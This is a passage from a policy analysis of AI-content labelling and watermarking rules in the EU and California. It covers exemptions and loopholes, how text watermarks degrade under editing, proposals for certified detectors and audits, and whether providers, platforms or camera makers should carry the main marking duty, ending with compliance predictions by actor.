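Assistive technology is a harder case. Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, pointed out that some people who cannot speak use AI voices in everyday conversation. Marking those voices as AI could misrepresent their words as synthetic and reveal a disability. Becker at first resisted an exemption because dishonest providers might claim it. The final law exempts systems designed primarily as assistive technology until 2029. The penalty for false claims is $50,000, equal to only ten days of the ordinary penalty. A company selling a general voice generator could be tempted to advertise it as an aid for people with speech difficulties, though its other advertising would probably show that the product was designed for general use.

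Reed Smith (2026) reports that the EU's final guidelines expanded the list of exempt output, which now includes translations, short outputs and some material that businesses use internally. The exemption for internal material applies only if the company doesn't intend to share it outside, uses the system in a controlled environment and guards against foreseeable misuse. Companies can easily claim to meet these conditions, and outsiders will find it hard to check until an unmarked picture gets out of the company.

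Advertisers also have a lawful way to avoid a visible label. According to Reed Smith, an AI picture counts as a deepfake if it makes the product look better than it is, but a real product in front of an AI-generated background doesn't. The frying-pan shop could therefore film its pan, keep the synthetic kitchen and drop the synthetic woman. As with the Chilean cereals, viewers would benefit from the change, because they would at least see the real pan.

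The personal-use exemption is probably the largest gap in the EU's rules on visible labels. An earlier draft of the guidelines denied the exemption to someone who shares a deepfake of a local mayor on social media to criticise the mayor's policies, according to Conventus Law. The final version contains no such limit. A political campaign and volunteers who make deepfakes on its behalf still have to label them, but a supporter who makes one unprompted does not. Viewers can't tell these cases apart, and a campaign may avoid the labelling duty by leaving deepfakes to its supporters.

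Downloadable models create a gap in both EU and California law. A shop that turned one into its own generator could become a provider under EU law and have to mark its output, but nobody outside the shop would know whether it had complied. California's law covers only systems that the public can access, so it doesn't apply to a private copy on someone's computer.

Foreign providers can also sometimes escape Article 50. It can apply to them when their system's output is used in the EU, but incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use is not enough on its own if they don't offer the system there. A provider might forbid European customers in its terms of service, do little to keep them out, and say that any European use was unauthorised. Even if a regulator defeated that argument, it might be unable to collect a fine.

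### Tests that would make marks checkable

Large providers are unlikely to leave marks out altogether, because anyone can notice a missing mark. They are more likely to use a mark that works in the company's own tests and fails in ordinary use. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, show how easily this could happen with text.

In a watermark like Google's SynthID-Text, the evidence carried by each word depends on that word and several before it. If it depends on the previous four, for example, changing one word can spoil the evidence at five positions. When someone replaces 10% of the words at random, the evidence at any given position then has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of surviving.

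The remaining evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the detector can't identify which positions have survived. It has to average the intact ones with the spoiled ones, which add noise. Reaching the same statistical confidence as before therefore requires a text 1/0.59², or nearly three, times as long. A provider that counted only the surviving words would estimate 1.7 times. In the longest texts for which Delbianco and colleagues compared the two methods, the simpler count implied that a watermark could survive if 36% of words were replaced, but the true limit was 20%.

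In a simulation, a cautious detector recognised only 24% of watermarked texts that were 200 tokens long after 10% of the words were replaced, and about two-thirds of the results were inconclusive. At 3,200 tokens, it recognised 90%. The European Code asks signatories to watermark text of more than 200 tokens, so a provider could comply fully and still produce many short texts that such a detector could not identify after light editing.

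The choice of test matters just as much. When the researchers set the detector using clean text and then gave it marked text with 15% of the words replaced, it wrongly rejected between 80% and nearly 100% of that text, instead of the intended 10%. A provider that reports only the clean result would be like a carmaker whose cars save fuel mainly in the laboratory. These figures come from an artificial model with random word replacements, so they aren't estimates of error rates for ChatGPT or Claude, but the same problem would arise with any real detector.

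Delbianco and colleagues propose that providers publish a certificate before releasing a system. It would state how well the detector works for texts of different lengths, languages and subjects, and after different kinds of editing, including the cases where it fails. For each text checked, the detector would issue a signed report with the version used and one of three results: mark supported, mark not supported or inconclusive. The provider would repeat the tests after any important change. A detector that can return "inconclusive" is less likely to lead to a false accusation, but a provider could also use that result to conceal a weak watermark, so regulators would need to see how often it occurs.

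Nemecek and colleagues want providers to release matched samples of text with and without the watermark, detectors that give a score instead of a yes or no, and the settings they use, including the share of output that gets no mark. They say providers could supply all of this cheaply now. Three of their other proposals need cooperation: accredited auditors to inspect the secret keys, one agreed set of tests, and a common way to query every company's detector.

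Some of this has begun. Signatories of the Code have until 2 February 2027 to make watermark detection interoperable. Nemecek and colleagues say that no accredited body exists to carry out audits, but the AI Office's new power to appoint outside auditors could fill much of that gap. An auditor could, for example, check how much of Claude's output is unmarked. It is less clear whether an auditor could determine if Anthropic uses a different key for each customer, because Article 50 requires the mark to be detectable but does not address anonymity.

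Wider access to detectors also helps people who remove marks, because they can check that a mark is gone. The Code lets signatories restrict text detectors to verified experts while the results remain unreliable. That seems a reasonable compromise if the experts include people the provider didn't choose. Regulators can do a lot of testing without special access, by opening ordinary accounts, generating files, editing them in ways they haven't announced and counting how many marks survive.

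### Who could carry the main duty

The parties that successfully took over tax and fuel duties knew the relevant fact, were few enough to supervise and had something to lose. Outsiders also need a way to check an AI mark or label, because a missing one won't show up in a tax return or bank record.

| Candidate | Does it know? | Are there few of them? | Can outsiders check? | Has it something to lose by failing? |
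|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Yes, for its own output | A few large ones, many small ones | Easily for pictures and video, partly for text | Yes, if it is large or has assets in the jurisdiction |
| Hosting service | It can find out whether a model marks its output | Fairly few | Yes, by downloading a model | Little, if it doesn't look |
| Deployer | Yes | No | Rarely | Little, if it is small |
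| Platform | Only if a mark or declaration arrives | Few large ones | Yes, with test uploads | Some, but it also earns money from unlabelled content |
| Camera maker | Yes, that its device made the recording | Fairly few | Yes, by buying a device | Yes, its sales in California |

Deployers do worst, but the EU makes them responsible for the visible label, partly because only they know what a clip is for. This may work for political parties and large advertisers, because rivals watch them and they have reputations to protect. For small businesses, it will probably fail as badly as the lodging tax did when Airbnb hosts were supposed to pay it themselves.

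Of the parties the law could regulate, only hosting services have much influence over downloadable models. But California's duty covers only what they do "knowingly", so they benefit from not testing the models they offer. The rule that counts each day as a separate violation also doesn't cover them, so a hosting service that left an unmarked model online for a year might owe $5,000, whereas a provider would owe $1.8 million. Requiring hosting services to test their most popular models would remove the advantage of not testing, but it wouldn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

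### The argument for providers

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes California's policy as a three-step plan: mark AI content as fake, mark much real content as real, and show both marks online. The debate in California was therefore mostly about details. But governments with few inspectors must choose which step to focus on first, and there is a good case for each.

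A provider can mark files without knowing what the customer will do with them, just as a fuel distributor can add dye without knowing how the fuel will be used. One engineering decision covers millions of files. For this reason, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a civil society group, supported extending the duty to every provider, calling it foundational to attach provenance information to all AI content. Platforms and viewers can do little with an unmarked file.

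TechNet, an association of technology companies, supported the law's general aims but wanted an exemption for systems sold to businesses. It argued that providers would otherwise be liable for content they neither know about nor control, but a provider can mark content without controlling it. Its objection that model developers would have to police their customers has more force, though the law requires developers to act only on what they already know. The exemption would move the duty from a few model developers to thousands of firms that build products on their models, as OpenAI's default setting already partly does for text.

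The stronger objection to requiring providers to mark their output is that people who want to deceive can switch to a generator that leaves no mark. The requirement still makes concealment less convenient, and it covers the many people who use a popular tool without thinking about marks. Viewers also learn nothing from the mark unless someone else reads it, which is the requirement's other weakness.

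### The argument for platforms

Most people encounter AI content on platforms. A few companies control most of what people see there, and a regulator can test them with a few dozen uploads. Automatic labels, like Airbnb's collection of lodging tax, don't depend on each user's honesty. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected when the legislature dropped the provider's duty to offer visible labels, because it considers them the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from. A platform can add such a label even if the creator doesn't want one.

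A platform can't always know whether unmarked content is fake, so a strict duty to label unmarked fakes would lead to mistakes like Facebook's removal of ordinary advertisements. People can also abuse the labels. ForensicVB, a company that supported SB 1000, told the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee that offenders reportedly label real images of child abuse as AI-generated so that investigators will look elsewhere. The Assembly analysis warns that someone could put an AI watermark on a genuine picture to discredit it.

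These are good reasons not to treat a label as proof of what is true, but they don't justify ignoring the marks on files that platforms receive. The strongest duty for platforms is therefore the narrow one of reading every standard mark, showing it where people will see it and keeping it in the file. California will soon require roughly this, while European viewers will still depend on the deployer's honesty and the platform's goodwill.

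Becker pointed out that this works only if providers use formats that platforms can read. Platforms are not required to read unusual formats, so a provider that used one could have complied with the original Act and still left viewers uninformed. SB 1000 now requires providers' marks to follow or work with industry standards. This closes the gap for California if platforms and providers agree on which standards count.

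### The argument for cameras

A camera rule relies on people with genuine pictures, who often have a reason to cooperate. Proof that a camera made a recording also remains useful when AI content comes from foreign services and downloadable models that no labelling law reaches. The Assembly analysis expresses the hope that people will eventually use provenance information to find content they can trust. If enough genuine pictures carried proof, unravelling could begin.

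But this will take years, because California's rule covers only new devices, and only as far as is technically feasible. Editing programs and platforms will also have to preserve the proof. Even then, someone can film a fake playing on a screen, and the recording will carry a genuine signature.

Provenance rules could also hurt honest people whose footage is unsigned. Someone who films police violence on an old phone would have no signature to show that the footage is real, and neither would a witness who switched the feature off for safety. California requires the mark to include the manufacturer, the device and the time, but not the owner's name. Some people will still have good reasons to leave it out. Until signed cameras are common, viewers should treat a signature as evidence that a picture is genuine, but should not treat a missing one as evidence of fakery.

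The provider is the best of the three to carry the main duty, with platforms required to pass the mark on. Neither duty is much use without the other. The camera rule costs little by comparison and is worth starting early because it will take a long time to work, but it can't replace the other two duties for the next several years.

### Predictions by actor

The predictions below cover the first two years after each duty takes effect and assume the laws don't change. The figures for large providers and platforms are based on direct tests. The figures for small deployers are extrapolated from influencers, most of whom disclose far less than the law requires, and from Airbnb hosts. No study has yet counted how many businesses label their deepfakes, and a few well-publicised fines could push labelling by small deployers above the estimates.

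| Actor | Likely compliance | Likely substitute | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large providers, pictures and video | Over 90% of files carry a readable mark when created | Marks that pass the provider's own tests but are easily lost | High |
| Large providers, text | Most mark longer texts in the EU, but detectors miss many short or edited ones | Marking only in the EU, or leaving it off by default for business customers | Medium |
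| Small and foreign providers | About half mark their output, often with unsigned metadata alone | Ignoring the law, or claiming an exemption | Low |
| Hosting services in California | Most remove a model after a specific complaint | Not testing what they offer | Medium |
| Large businesses and agencies in the EU | Most label obvious deepfakes | Vague labels, or advertisements designed to need none | Low |
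| Small businesses and influencers in the EU | Fewer than a third of required labels | Silence, or a claim of personal use | Medium |
| Private individuals in China | A minority declare their AI content | Silence, leaving the platform to detect it | Low |
| Large platforms in California | Labels on over 80% of files that arrive with a standard mark, but on fewer than half of all deepfakes | Labels that viewers overlook | Medium |
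| Camera makers in California | Nearly all new models can sign recordings | A setting that is easy to switch off | Medium |
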